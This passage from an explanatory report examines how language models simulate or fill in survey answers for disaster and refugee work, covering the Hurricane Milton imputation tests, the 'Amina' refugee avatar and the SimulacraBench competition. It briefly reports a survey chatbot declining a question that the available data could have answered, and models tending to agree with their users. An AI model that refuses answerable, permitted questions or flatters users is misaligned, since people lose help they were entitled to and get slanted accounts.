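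A language model trained on reports that storms often cut off the people they hurt most might reasonably estimate that 40% is too low. But it can't determine whether the right figure is 45% or 60%, and an agency that accepts its estimate is making an assumption that the agency's data can't check. Testing that assumption requires information about some of the silent households from another source, such as visits to a few of them or satellite images of the damage.

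### Hiding answers and trying to recover them

To test imputation, researchers usually delete answers they already have and see how well each method restores them. Verme (2023), in *Predicting Poverty with Missing Incomes*, did this with household incomes, for example, to compare statistical and machine-learning models of poverty. Wang, Guo and McCarty deleted answers from their 189 test respondents in four ways:

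- They deleted a fifth of the answers on time use and the storm at random.
- They deleted answers more often for people on low incomes and for ethnic minorities.
- They deleted storm answers more often for people who had prepared less.
- They deleted all eight storm answers for anyone who met at least two of four conditions: a low income, membership of a minority, a rented home, or a health difficulty. The researchers called these people "compound-vulnerable", and there were 72 of them.

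They compared Claude with three established methods for filling in missing answers. The first excludes people with large gaps, gives more weight to similar people who did answer, and fills the remaining small gaps several times to show the uncertainty. The second, chained equations, goes through the questions in turn, predicting each missing answer from the person's other answers and then using the real answer of someone with a similar prediction. The third, missForest, predicts each missing answer with many decision trees and repeats the process until the results settle.

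The table shows the typical error on the deleted storm answers, measured in steps of the five-point scale, with large errors weighted more heavily. The column headings show whose answers the researchers deleted.

| Method | Anyone's, at random | More from poor and minority people | More from the less prepared | All from the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missForest | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
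| Chained equations | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.67 |
| Weighting and repeated filling | 1.83 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.72 |
| Claude, background only | 1.32 | 1.39 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| Claude with real answers from others | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.44 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. They gave Claude a summary of how the 757 other respondents had answered, arranged according to the theory of protective behaviour, and the full answers of the five people most similar to the person being simulated. For vulnerable people, they also included how much other vulnerable people's answers differed from the average.

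missForest, which dates from 2012 and involves no language model, was the most accurate in three of the four tests. Claude won when all the storm answers of vulnerable people were missing, by 1.44 to 1.50. That is a lead of 4% in a test with 72 such people, and the researchers did not calculate whether chance could explain it.

The researchers put more weight on bias, the average error when overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. In that test, missForest's answers were 0.63 steps too low on average, while Claude's were only 0.12 too low. The evidence for this advantage is shaky, because when they reran Claude's method in the same test to see which of its parts helped, its answers were 0.30 steps too high.

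The test was also easier for Claude than a disaster would be. Claude's extra information about vulnerable people came from vulnerable people who had replied, and after a real storm these people might be impossible to reach. The deletion depended on income, ethnicity, housing and health, which the survey had recorded for everyone, so strictly it is not a severe case of answers missing because of what they are, although the researchers describe it as one.

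Deleting answers from people who had prepared less does fit the description, and it produced the result that theory predicts. All eight methods compared gave answers that were too high, by between 0.22 and 1.03 steps, because they relied mostly on answers from people who were better prepared. Even that test included only people who had completed an online questionnaire within weeks of the hurricane, so it missed those who had lost their home or internet connection for longer.

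### Errors that cancel

An average bias near zero can also hide large errors. In the test that removed more answers from poor and minority respondents, one version of Claude, given five complete questionnaires as examples, had zero overall bias on the storm questions. But its answers averaged 0.41 steps too low for the 39 vulnerable people with missing data and 0.34 too high for the 47 others. The researchers' own method showed the same pattern, at 0.46 too low and 0.23 too high.

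If the question were how badly the storm had disrupted people's lives, such a model would get the state average right but make the poorest households look better off than they were and the rest look worse off. Wang, Guo and McCarty recommend that anyone who imputes survey answers always report the bias separately for the groups with the most missing data. An agency can do this only if it has some real answers from those groups to compare with the imputed ones.

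### When a model should decline to answer

The last stage was a chatbot that answered questions about the survey's results. To prevent invented figures, the program looked up the relevant counts from the 757 questionnaires, passed them to the model and required it to base every number on them. If the counts did not cover the question, the model had to say so.

In one exchange, a user asked whether people with flexible schedules found it less stressful to prepare. The chatbot answered that 26.2% of people with very flexible schedules were not stressed at all, compared with 9.6% of those without flexibility. Both figures came from the counts it had received. In another exchange, a user asked whether people who had been through several hurricanes started to prepare earlier. The chatbot declined to answer because it had the totals for each question but not a table that combined the two questions.

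This refusal was honest but not very helpful, because the survey had asked everyone both questions, so a person with a spreadsheet could have made the table. The evaluation had only three exchanges, far too few to show how often the chatbot invents a number.

The safeguard also did not apply to imputation, where it would matter most. A model that fills gaps returns a number for every gap, even when it has little or no evidence. An agency would need a version that could leave a gap unfilled, or at least mark the answers based on little evidence.

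### Predicting poverty from older surveys

Governments and development banks imputed survey answers long before language models existed. Poverty statistics depend on long interviews about everything a household consumes. According to the World Bank's *Bridging the survey gap*, some of the world's largest and most vulnerable economies conduct these only once every five or ten years. Shorter surveys in between record facts such as schooling, jobs and housing. Analysts use the older, long survey to estimate how these facts relate to consumption, then apply that relationship to the newer, short one. The World Bank has estimated poverty in India and Nigeria this way.

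To find out how well this works, the World Bank held a public contest from November 2025 to February 2026. Its *Poverty Prediction Challenge* (2026) reports that 1,322 people registered and submitted more than 500 valid solutions. Contestants could use any method. They received three surveys that included consumption data and had to predict household spending and poverty rates for three newer surveys with that data removed. During the contest they saw their scores only for data from 2015 to 2018. The final ranking depended on data from 2022, after the pandemic.

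The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* reports that models based on facts such as schooling, housing and employment often indicated that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Suppose that in the older survey 70% of households have a wage earner, and that 20% of these are poor, compared with 60% of the others. Overall poverty is 32%. In the newer survey 75% have a wage earner, so the model predicts that poverty has dropped to 30%. But prices have risen faster than wages, and 35% of the households with a wage earner are now poor. If the rate among the others is still 60%, the true overall rate is about 41%. Nothing in the newer survey reveals the mistake, because the model's only information about poverty among households with a wage earner comes from before prices rose.

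This problem is different from households not responding. Every household in the newer survey had replied, but the consumption figures were missing for all of them. The models relied on a link between jobs and poverty that had since changed. The same problem arises when a language model simulates people after an attack or a flood.

Contestants could submit several models but had to choose one for the final ranking, and nearly half did not choose their strongest. Of those who could have finished in the top ten, only one did. Small differences in the scores from 2015 to 2018 often vanished or reversed in 2022. An agency would be making the same kind of choice if it picked a simulation because it had matched last year's needs assessment slightly better than the alternatives, and conditions would have changed more in the meantime.

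The World Bank found that including questions that record a shock directly is a partial remedy, although these are rarely available in countries with little data. In a needs assessment, such questions might ask whether a family has skipped meals or sold its animals since the flood. They fit into a short phone call, and a model given the answers would no longer have to infer hunger from schooling or occupation.

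## Ask Amina, a simulated Sudanese refugee

In May 2025 the United Nations University Centre for Policy Research, a think tank within the United Nations, put an invented refugee online as a talking video avatar. The character, Amina, is a middle-aged Sudanese woman living in Metche, an overcrowded camp in eastern Chad. Aid workers could ask Amina about refugees' needs and hear a reply within seconds. Albrecht (2025), in *Does the United Nations need agents?*, reports that the character answered 80% of survey questions correctly. The project also invented Abdalla, a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group from which many people in Darfur have fled, for negotiators to practise with.

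This project created one simulated refugee instead of a silicon sample, and compared each of her replies with the most common answer in a report. Its 80% score therefore measures something different from the accuracy figures in the American and Kenyan tests.

### How the character answers

Amina's face and voice come from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes video avatars. Her words come from an OpenAI language model, which People of Color in Tech's *The UN Has Created AI-Generated Refugees* (2025) identifies as GPT-4o mini.

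When a user asks whether Amina feels safe outside the camp, the program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with a short description of Amina. The model then writes a reply for the avatar to speak. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model use facts it did not learn in training, such as the size of last month's food ration. Amina's program looks up published documents, whereas in the Hurricane Milton study Claude could look up the questionnaires of similar people.

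Albrecht used AI agents from a company called Novapersonas to find and organize those documents. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal through many steps without instructions for each one. The paper calls the ones Albrecht used "anthropologist agents". They gathered several dozen surveys, reports and articles about refugees and fighters in Chad and Sudan. They also gathered a similar number of cultural items, including literature, folklore, religious texts, local news, social media posts and discussions among Sudanese people abroad.

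Albrecht's ideal agent would find the right research, collect what a people has written and made, analyse it by the standards of research ethics, and keep it up to date. The paper presents the pilot as a first step, far short of that ideal. The paper lists the kinds of document used but not the documents themselves, so readers can't tell how much of the material came from refugees. Albrecht acknowledges that few people in Darfur are online, partly because fighters have destroyed telephone networks, and suggests that people in nearby towns and Sudanese people abroad can supply the missing material. Their experience may differ greatly from that of a woman in Metche.

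Citations from other AI tools suggest where such material tends to come from. allAfrica's *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* (2026) examined 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave when answering humanitarian questions about ten African countries. Organizations based in the country in question accounted for 5.5% of them, and UN agencies and other multilateral bodies for 68.8%. This may be partly because multilateral bodies publish most of the reports. But a character built from such reports would describe a camp largely as aid agencies describe it.

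### Twenty questions

Albrecht tested Amina with 20 questions whose answers came from four sources: a November 2021 nutrition survey in Chad by UNHCR and the World Food Programme; the two agencies' February 2021 report on food aid in the refugee camps; *War in Sudan* (2025), a statement the Norwegian Refugee Council published on behalf of 23 aid organizations; and UNHCR's monitoring of people who had just crossed the border.

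A reply counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among the people surveyed. For example, 58% had borrowed money, so "yes" was correct, and a real refugee who had never borrowed and said so would have been marked wrong. The paper doesn't explain how Albrecht chose the questions or who judged the replies.

| Source | Questions | Amina's correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition survey, 2021 | 4 | 2 |
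| Report on food aid, 2021 | 3 | 2 |
| NRC press release, 2025 | 8 | 8 |
| UNHCR border monitoring, 2024 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 16 |

Under this rule, always naming the most common answer would score 20 out of 20 by definition, but nobody could do that without the survey results. On the twelve yes-or-no questions, a program that always said yes would have scored 10, while Amina scored 8.

Amina said yes to ten of the twelve questions, including the two for which the correct answer was no. It said it had some schooling, although 77% of the women surveyed had none, and that its children had gone to school in Sudan in 2023, although 54% of households said theirs had not. On the other two questions, about anaemia and measles vaccination, it replied that it had no diagnosis and no records. Albrecht counted both replies as wrong, but many real people wouldn't know whether they were anaemic without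 a blood test.

All eight remaining replies counted as correct. One question listed four dangers of the journey and asked which Amina had faced. Amina named three, including physical assault. That was the most common answer among refugees, although only 36% of them had reported it.

A real refugee would not have scored 20 either. For 14 of the questions, the paper gives the share of people who chose the most common answer, and these shares average about 71%. A person picked at random would match the most common answer on about 10 of the 14, as Amina did. A higher score would have made Amina less like a typical individual. A lower score might have meant either a bad simulation or an unusual but believable refugee, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

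### Where the correct answers came from

Several of the correct answers did not come from people like Amina. The two sources from 2021 predate the war that began in April 2023 and drove most of Metche's residents out of Sudan. The report on food aid probably used a survey from December 2020, and UNHCR and World Food Programme's *Food and Cash Assistance Post-Distribution Monitoring in Refugee Camps, December 2020* describes a refugee population from Sudan, the Central African Republic and Nigeria. Three of Amina's four errors were on questions based on the 2021 sources, and some of these may reflect a difference between two groups of refugees rather than a fault in the simulation.

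The five questions on flight and family came from interviews at the border. UNHCR's *P21* (2024), a dashboard of these monitoring interviews for September and October 2024, covers 582 households interviewed at two entry points, Birak and Kulbus, a few days after they arrived. None had lived in a camp like Metche for a year or more, as Amina supposedly had.

The press release is the weakest source, and it supplied the most questions, eight. Two of them ask whether most refugees are women and children, which is a matter of population counts, not opinion. Two more concern children's access to school, and two concern dependence on food aid. One of the school questions asks whether education, nutrition or medical care is the biggest challenge facing children in the camp. Albrecht took education as correct because 83% of children had no access to school, but the press release does not report that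 anyone had asked refugees to rank the three. For a question on how good the protection and education services were, the correct answer was the aid organizations' own warning that most refugees lacked them, and a character built partly from aid agencies' reports would be expected to agree with it.

Without the press release, Amina got 8 of 12 questions right, or 67%. Both totals are small. If the 20 questions had been a random sample of all the questions an agency might ask, 16 correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 56% to 94%. Albrecht recommends interpreting the results with caution because the sample is small and the character may answer the same question differently the next time.

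Amina may also have had access to the answers. Albrecht kept the four sources out of the document collection, but the paper concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can know what the model learned in training. Other reports in the collection may also have repeated the same figures. When asked whether most refugees in the camp were women and children, Amina answered with a statistic, as a report would, saying that nearly 90% were. MMC (2024), a study by the Mixed Migration Centre and UNHCR, had given the share as 89% a few months earlier.

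The result spread without its caveats. Two weeks later, the blog post *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) repeated the 80% figure and said that the questions were not in Amina's training data. It did not explain that "correct" meant matching the most common answer.

### What the author proposed

Albrecht suggests that agencies could use personas like Amina for rapid needs assessments where interviews are too dangerous or too slow, as in a war zone or an epidemic. Agencies could also use the personas to make a quick case to donors, prepare a questionnaire, or check survey answers that look improbable. The most ambitious proposal is to question simulated people who are about to be displaced and use their replies to predict where real people will go. Albrecht would combine this with Project Jetson, UNHCR's system for forecasting displacement in Somalia.

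The paper presents personas as an addition to interviews, but it also argues that they could sometimes replace older methods and that simulated data may be better than none. Eastern Chad is a poor example of a place without data, however. UNHCR's interviewers spoke to 3,855 newly arrived households there in September 2024, according to ReliefWeb's *Projet 21*, and to 629 in a single week of December 2025, according to a later ReliefWeb summary. The argument for simulated data is stronger for a besieged town that interviewers can't enter, but there would be fewer recent documents to build a persona from and no survey to check it against.

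Albrecht's other main argument is that real surveys are also biased. Untrained interpreters distort what people say, and refugees may tell an outsider whatever seems likely to bring aid. Both are real problems, but a character built from survey reports inherits them. If refugees exaggerate hunger to an interviewer, the report will exaggerate it, and so will the character. A simulation would avoid this only if enough of its material came from conversations among refugees, and the paper does not show that Amina's did.

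The paper recommends that a persona be able to explain which documents it used for a reply and how they led to its conclusion. Albrecht points out that this is possible for documents the program looked up but much harder for what the model learned in training. As further safeguards, the paper recommends that agencies begin with small pilots and connect personas to their existing forecasting tools.

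The strongest recommendation is that refugee-led organizations from Darfur, representing the people Amina portrays, should review and approve the persona and have the right to change the system or direct its development. Albrecht writes that their role should not be "merely consultative". The paper does not report that any such organization reviewed Amina before it went online. The acknowledgments thank students, an art director and an adviser who used to work for Doctors Without Borders, among others.

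Such a review could catch an offensive or implausible portrayal, but it could not establish how many families in Metche borrow money for food, because members of a refugee organization would have to ask the families. The review would also cost money, since Albrecht wants communities to receive training and resources for the work, and the blog post calls for as much investment in regulation as in the tools. These costs weaken the case for personas as a cheap substitute.

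### The reaction

The Centre presented the characters at a workshop on 15 May 2025. United Nations University's *AI agents in humanitarian action* lists six speakers, including staff of UN bodies, a military fellow and a manager at Meta, and notes that taking part did not mean endorsing the technology. Albrecht reports that one participant asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of real ones could tell their own stories. Others pointed out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves in real life". Some feared that the characters would reinforce staff members' biases or play down real suffering. Participants also saw a possible use in training, where aid workers could examine their assumptions before meeting a real community.

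The press began covering the project in July. 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees* opened with a conversation in which Amina, who appears on screen in a blue blazer, told the reporter it was "hanging in there, yeah". The reporter pointed out that the UN considers the dehumanization of refugees a major problem, and that the project used "an inhuman technology" to teach people about them. People of Color in Tech quoted the reporter's judgment that the replies felt "generic and stilted", as if they came from UN reports rather than interviews with refugees.

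Albrecht told 404 Media that the team was "just playing around with the concept" and was not proposing the characters as solutions for the UN, let alone for UNHCR. The team had wanted to provoke an emotional reaction and start a discussion of the ethics. "You create a kind of straw man to see how people attack it," Albrecht said. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who leads the Centre's work on AI policy, argued that a company would sooner or later deploy such agents in humanitarian work without much thought about principles, so the UN should face the problems first.

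This defence fits the workshop and the paper's repeated description of the project as a pilot, but it fits less well with how the team had presented the idea in May. Two days after the workshop, *AI agents in global governance* (Albrecht, 2025) called virtual representations of underrepresented groups "a promising solution". The paper also suggested that rapid replies from Amina could help decide which population donors should prioritize. Publishing an accuracy score, which a provocation does not need, invited readers to judge Amina as a working tool.

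### One voice for a divided camp

A single character gives one answer to each question, but refugees often disagree. UNHCR asked newly arrived Sudanese families in Chad which category of items they needed most. In one of the two years on its dashboard, sleeping materials, kitchen utensils, household items, hygiene products and construction materials each received between 17% and 23% of the replies. A character that named the most common of these would be counted as correct under the rule used for Amina, although 77% of families had given a different answer.

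A character that always gives the most common answer is also unusual. On the five questions from UNHCR's border monitoring, the most common answers had shares of 57%, 36%, 64%, 53% and 54%. If the answers were unrelated, only about 4% of households would have given all five. Real answers are probably related, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but most households would still differ from such a character on at least one answer.

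These differences can matter for planning. In July 2024 the Mixed Migration Centre interviewed 611 people who had recently fled to two Chadian border towns, Adré and Tiné. Its sample was not random, so the percentages describe only the people interviewed. Overall, 76% would go back to Sudan someday if the war ended, and 17% would not return under any circumstances. In Adré 4% ruled out returning, compared with 33% in Tiné. In Tiné 84% needed water and 47% needed cash, compared with 50% and 21% in Adré.

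If Amina said that it hoped to go home, its answer would match the majority's, and an agency that consulted only Amina might neglect the families who need land, schooling and work in Chad permanently. Using such a character to check for improbable survey answers would make this neglect worse, because the answers of refugees who never want to return would look improbable.

Researchers in eastern Chad distinguish groups that a single character merges. For a study by SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, and a Chadian partner, interviewers visited four camps in April and May 2024. The survey covered 264 women, according to XCEPT (2025), a research programme on cross-border conflicts. The researchers distinguished people who had just fled, refugees who had been in Chad since the Darfur war of 2003 and 2004, and the Chadians who live around them. They also held 41 longer interviews.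 Amina can be only one kind of refugee, but a woman who arrived last year may want different things from an aid agency than one who has raised her children in a camp.

A simulated sample avoids part of this problem. A thousand personas can split 760 to 170 on whether to go home, with the rest undecided. Those figures may well be wrong, because models often understate the differences within groups or exaggerate the differences between them, but a researcher can measure the error by comparing the figures with a survey. If a researcher asked Amina the same question a thousand times, her replies would vary by chance, and that variation would not show how many people in Metche disagree.

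A user can ask a simulated character why and follow up on the answer, which a table of percentages doesn't allow. Neither Amina nor a single real refugee can represent a camp, but what a real refugee says is true of at least one person, and it may be something the interviewer had not thought to ask about. In the World Food Programme story *From aid to autonomy*, Wilton met Faical, a Metche resident who was waiting to collect food. Faical was grateful for the help but said that what mattered now was to work for Chad. The story is about self-reliance, so the programme had a reason to feature someone with that view. When the project asked Amina what would make life better for people in the region, the reply was more humanitarian support, bigger food rations, clean water, health care, safe spaces for women and schooling, with no mention of work.

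The team relayed Amina's reply to Abdalla, the simulated commander, who endorsed the same priorities, including safe spaces for women. Albrecht describes the points of agreement as surprising and as possible common ground for the two sides. A simpler explanation is that the same kind of model wrote both parts, and models trained as helpful chatbots tend to be agreeable. All 20 of Amina's replies in the survey test end with an offer to tell the user more, which is typical of chatbots but not of people answering a questionnaire. An agency that staged such a dialogue to find out whether two groups would accept a project could easily mistake the model's tendency to agree for the groups' consent.

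Aid bodies have since tested simulation without a character to talk to. UNHCR, UNICEF and the World Bank run SimulacraBench with Stanford University and the UN's behavioural scientists. According to MacLennan and colleagues, one of its aims is to find out whether models capture the diversity of a population.

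## SimulacraBench, a test on unreleased United Nations surveys

Albrecht checked Amina against 20 published answers. In August 2026, the UN agencies and Stanford University opened SimulacraBench, a much larger test that uses unreleased survey answers. Teams write programs that predict how tens of thousands of people answered. NeurIPS (2026), a large AI research conference, chose it as one of its 16 competitions for the year, under the title *Synthetic Humanitarian Surveys at Scale*.

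The organizers believe that people already use AI to fill gaps in data about hard-to-reach populations, and that nobody knows how well it works. The competition's website, SimulacraBench's *Benchmarking AI's Ability to Augment Development Data* (2026), lists three uses: trying out questionnaires, filling in missing answers, and exploring how subgroups might respond if something changed. MacLennan and colleagues, who announced the competition, give the example of vaccination, where a good model might distinguish communities that distrust vaccines from those that live too far from a clinic. The two groups need different programmes. A bad model, they warn, "launders a bad guess into an official-looking number" and could send help to the wrong place. They add that AI cannot replace listening to communities.

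### The three surveys

UNHCR's survey, ERPIS, covered Syrian refugee households in four countries of asylum. In UNICEF's survey, adults in ten countries answered questions about the influence of religion and about vaccination. The World Bank's survey is a skills assessment that job seekers completed online in one sitting. Most of them were in South Africa, and the others were in Lesotho and Nigeria.

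| | Syrian refugees (UNHCR) | Faith and immunization (UNICEF) | Job seekers (World Bank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Rounds of the survey | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respondents | 10,300 | 19,800 | 6,900 |
| Questions in total | 285 | 19 | 106 |
| Answers the program always receives | 17 | 7 | 9 |
| Answers it has to predict | 213 | 12 | 76 |
| Average number of answer options | 3.8 | 4.5 | 7.0 |

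Only the first survey is specifically about displaced people, who make up 28% of the respondents. The job seekers had to be online to take part, so they are probably easier to reach than most of the people aid agencies worry about missing.

The organizers have given different counts. MacLennan and colleagues announced four survey programmes in 15 countries, while the website lists three surveys, 14 countries and about 40,000 respondents. The figures in the table add up to 37,000 respondents and 17 countries. A total of 14 countries would mean that some appear in more than one survey. Neither source explains what happened to the fourth programme.

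### The code goes to the data

Most AI competitions give teams part of the data to train their models and keep the rest for the test. Syrian refugees' survey answers are too sensitive to share, so the organizers keep all of them and have the teams submit programs.

A team first downloads a starter kit that describes each survey, including the wording of every question, the permitted answers, and any earlier answer that determines whether a person is asked the question. For example, a survey might ask people when they expect to leave only if they said they plan to go home. The kit also has a program that generates practice data in the same format as the real surveys. The organizers invented the percentages in the practice data and the relations between its answers, so a team can use the data to check whether its program runs, but not to learn about Syrian refugees. The kit also includes the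 grading program and a tutorial in the UN's six official languages.

The team then submits its code, with a list of any language models the code needs from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The organizers install everything, disconnect the computer from the network and run the program on data from the real respondents. The team receives one score and the running time.

Programs run without network access, so they cannot send refugees' answers to anyone or look anything up during the test. Because the answers are unreleased, a model cannot have memorized individual ones. Its training data may still include summaries, since UNHCR publishes reports and dashboards on many of its surveys, but a program that used only the overall percentages would score about zero on the competition's scale.

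The design also excludes the strongest models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, because they run on their providers' servers, which an offline program cannot contact. Teams have to use models that anyone can download. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, such models were worth at most about a third as many respondents as the best commercial one. The winning score will therefore probably understate what simulation can do. But the test is realistic for an agency that refuses to send refugees' answers to an outside company, because that agency is also limited to downloadable models.

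### The log score

The organizers want programs to give an honest probability for each answer. The scoring needs some care because an obvious method rewards exaggeration.

The obvious way to score forecasters, by the probability they assigned to what happened, can reward a wrong forecast over a correct one. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, gives the example of rolling a six on a die, which has a probability of about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% scores 0.17 when a six comes up and 0.83 when it does not, for an average of 0.72. A forecaster who wrongly says 5% averages 0.80.

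The log score solves this by making a forecaster's penalty the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, with the minus sign removed. The penalty is 0.11 if the forecaster gave the true answer 90%, 0.69 for 50%, 2.30 for 10% and 4.61 for 1%. Forecasters get the lowest average penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

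The organizers then rescale the result so that the crowd marginal scores 0 and perfection scores 1. The crowd marginal is a forecast that assigns every person the shares of the whole population. If 70% of all respondents said yes, it gives each of them a 70% chance of having said yes. Perfection means giving 100% to every answer that people actually chose, which costs nothing. The simplest formula that fits this description is

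score = 1 − (average penalty of the program ÷ average penalty of the crowd marginal)

and the examples that follow use it.

Suppose a population consists of two equal groups. In one, 90% answer yes to a question, and in the other 50% do, so 70% answer yes overall. The crowd marginal assigns each person a 70% chance of answering yes. Its log loss is 0.357 for the 70% who said yes and 1.204 for the 30% who said no, an average of 0.611.

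A forecaster who knows both rates predicts 90% for people in the first group and 50% for people in the second. The average penalty is 0.325 in the first group and 0.693 in the second, which averages 0.509 overall. The score is 1 − 0.509/0.611, about 0.17.

Another forecaster is overconfident and predicts 99% for the first group. The penalty is now almost zero for the nine in ten people who said yes, but it rises from 2.30 to 4.61 for the one who said no. The average penalty in the first group rises to 0.470, the overall average rises to 0.581, and the score falls to about 0.05. The table adds three more forecasts for the same population.

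| Forecast | First group (truth: 90%) | Second group (truth: 50%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rates correct | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Difference half as large as in reality | 80% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Overconfident about the first group | 99% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Crowd marginal | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Difference correct, both rates 20 points too low | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| Even split | 50% | 50% | −0.13 |

If each forecaster had to name the likelier answer for every person, the first five would all be right about 70% of the time, so counting correct guesses would not distinguish their forecasts.

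The first row also shows how to read the results when they come. In that example, 0.17 is the highest score anyone could get knowing only each person's group, even though the maximum is 1. The highest possible score on the UN surveys is unknown, because no one knows how far the answers the program receives determine the ones it has to predict.

To score above zero, a program has to be well calibrated and also tell people apart, for instance by recognizing that refugees who have found work answer differently from those who have not. MacLennan and colleagues explain the scoring through calibration, but the crowd marginal is calibrated too, since it predicts a 70% chance of yes for everyone when 70% of people say yes.

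The scale is stricter than the one Hu and colleagues used for SimBench, because an even split across the answers scores below zero instead of zero. A forecast that gets every difference between groups right can also score below zero if it misjudges the general level badly enough. Earlier tests suggest that this will happen often, because the models' errors about levels tended to be larger than their errors about differences.

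Scores also have no lower limit. The chatbot that Durmus and colleagues tested gave a 1.35% probability to an answer that 41% of Americans chose. If that question had only two answers, the chatbot would score about −1.6 for Americans. Smith found similar overconfidence in simulated samples. A team can protect itself from very low scores by moving its predictions closer to the average.

This protection has a drawback for an agency. In the table, halving the real difference between the groups lowers the score by 0.05, while overstating it by only nine points lowers the score by 0.12. This is because the log score heavily penalizes near-certainty. A team unsure how much two groups differ will therefore usually score better by understating the difference, so the winning program may make refugees look more alike than they are.

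### What one score leaves out

Suppose that the two groups in the example make up 900 of 1,000 people, and the other 100 are newly displaced, 40% of whom would answer yes. A program gets the first two groups exactly right but gives the newly displaced the same 90% as the first group, which is 50 points too high. It still beats the crowd marginal, with a score of about 0.05.

That is the same score as the overconfident forecaster's. The first program needs better information about displaced people, while the second only needs to make less confident predictions. Because the organizers return no breakdown by question or group, neither team could tell from its score which problem it had, and neither could an agency choosing between the programs.

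Ratto's findings on disadvantaged people give reason to worry that errors will be concentrated in particular groups. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* proposes the Fidelity Parity Ratio, which compares how faithful a simulation is to different groups, and treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning. Every model in the study fell below four-fifths on disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status. A competition could compute such a ratio alongside its main score.

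The single score may also hide differences between the surveys. If every predicted answer counted equally and everyone had answered every question, the refugee survey would make up 74% of the total, because it has 213 questions to predict, compared with a third if the three surveys counted equally. A program that predicted vaccination well and refugees' answers poorly could therefore score well if the surveys counted equally and badly if the answers did.

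Returning so little limits what a team can learn about the people surveyed. A score for Syrian widows in one country might rest on a few dozen households, and a team that submitted many slightly different programs could work out how those households had answered. Even with a single score, a team that changes its prediction for one question and sees the score go up learns which way the real answers lean.

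A closed competition can give more detail than SimulacraBench does. Stanford AIMS Lab describes another contest that runs submitted code on private data. That contest gives teams feedback under anonymous IDs and forbids them from working out which subjects or benchmarks the IDs stand for. SimulacraBench's organizers could give similar feedback on groups of respondents, provided each group was large enough.

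UNHCR has also tried sharing sensitive data by replacing real records with artificial ones that keep the statistical properties of the originals. *Differentially Private Synthetic Microdata* describes the method, which mathematically limits what anyone can learn about a single person. Anyone can then analyse the data group by group. UNHCR found this most useful for its registration records, which cover every refugee it registers, and less so for sample surveys. Publishing an artificial copy of a survey would also make it unsuitable for a test like SimulacraBench, because models could then learn from the copy.

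### What a good score would mean

The competition's period for trying out programs ended on 13 November 2026, and teams submit their written reports through OpenReview, a website for reviewing research papers. By 5 December the organizers appeared to have published no scores, winning methods or analysis. They have promised to publish the winning algorithms under a licence that allows free non-commercial use.

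A good score would bear most directly on one of the organizers' three uses, filling in missing answers. Each program receives 7 to 17 of each person's answers and predicts the rest, much as an agency would after a phone call that ended early. The test covers the other two uses only loosely. A good score would not show that a program can spot a confusing question, because the agencies had already written the questions. It also would not show what a group would do if its rations or its right to work changed, because every answer comes from people living under the conditions of the time.

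Even for missing answers, the comparison is incomplete. The competition's two published baselines are the crowd marginal and a language model's prediction, which it calls an LLM prior. Neither is an established imputation method such as missForest, which beat Claude in three of the four tests on the Hurricane Milton survey. An agency with half-finished questionnaires also has many complete ones, and it would need to know whether a simulation beats the software that statisticians already use to fill the gaps.

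Concluding from a good score that a model can stand in for people nobody has interviewed would be a larger step. Hullman and Broska (2026) call this reasoning validate-then-simulate. Researchers show that a model gives roughly human answers in one setting, then treat simulated and real people as interchangeable in a related one. For example, some have argued that language models can be used to study human trust in general because they reproduce the main results of trust games, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Hullman and Broska class the approach as heuristic, meaning it relies on a rule of thumb instead of a guarantee.

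An aid agency's comparable use would be in a new emergency, where conditions would differ from those in SimulacraBench. UNHCR knew enough about Syrian refugees to write 285 questions for them, and interviewers reached 10,300 households. The test therefore leaves out everyone the interviewers missed, who are the people an agency would most like to simulate. Journalists, researchers and aid workers have written about Syrian refugees for more than a decade. A model's training data contains far less about the families who fled Ancuabe in April 2026, and may contain nothing about what they need now.

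UNHCR conducted the refugee survey twice, which allows a partial test of how a model handles change. If a program predicted the second round as well as the first and got the direction of any change right, that would be better evidence that it can be used in a shifting situation than one score over both rounds. Only the organizers could make this comparison, because only they hold the answers.

NeurIPS lets competition organizers publish an analysis afterwards, and SimulacraBench's organizers could use theirs to report errors for women, for the least educated or for each country of asylum without releasing any household's record. They could also describe what part refugees had in the test. The NeurIPS call for proposals strongly encouraged humanitarian projects to involve the community concerned and discouraged "parachute science", in which outside researchers study a community and leave without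 involving it. MacLennan and colleagues particularly invite entries from the Global South, but their announcement mentions no role for Syrian refugees in choosing which questions the programs should answer or which errors would do the most harm.

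## Asking people which aid they would choose

A needs assessment shows what people lack, but not how much of one thing they would give up to get more of another. An agency with a fixed budget needs to know both, because money spent on flour cannot also be given out as cash. Methods for measuring such trade-offs are called preference elicitation.

### From rankings to trade-offs

The simplest method is to ask people to rank a list of options. A woman who ranks food above cash may want only one more sack of flour before she would rather have money, but a ranking cannot show this.

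Interviewers can also ask about willingness to pay, the most someone would pay for an item. This produces a dollar figure, but poor people can offer only a little for anything, and some answer with the shop price instead of what the item is worth to them.

In a choice experiment, people choose between packages whose contents change from one question to the next. Market researchers call this conjoint analysis. As *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) explains, the method assumes that a product is a bundle of attributes, that each attribute contributes to its value, and that buyers choose the bundle with the highest total value.

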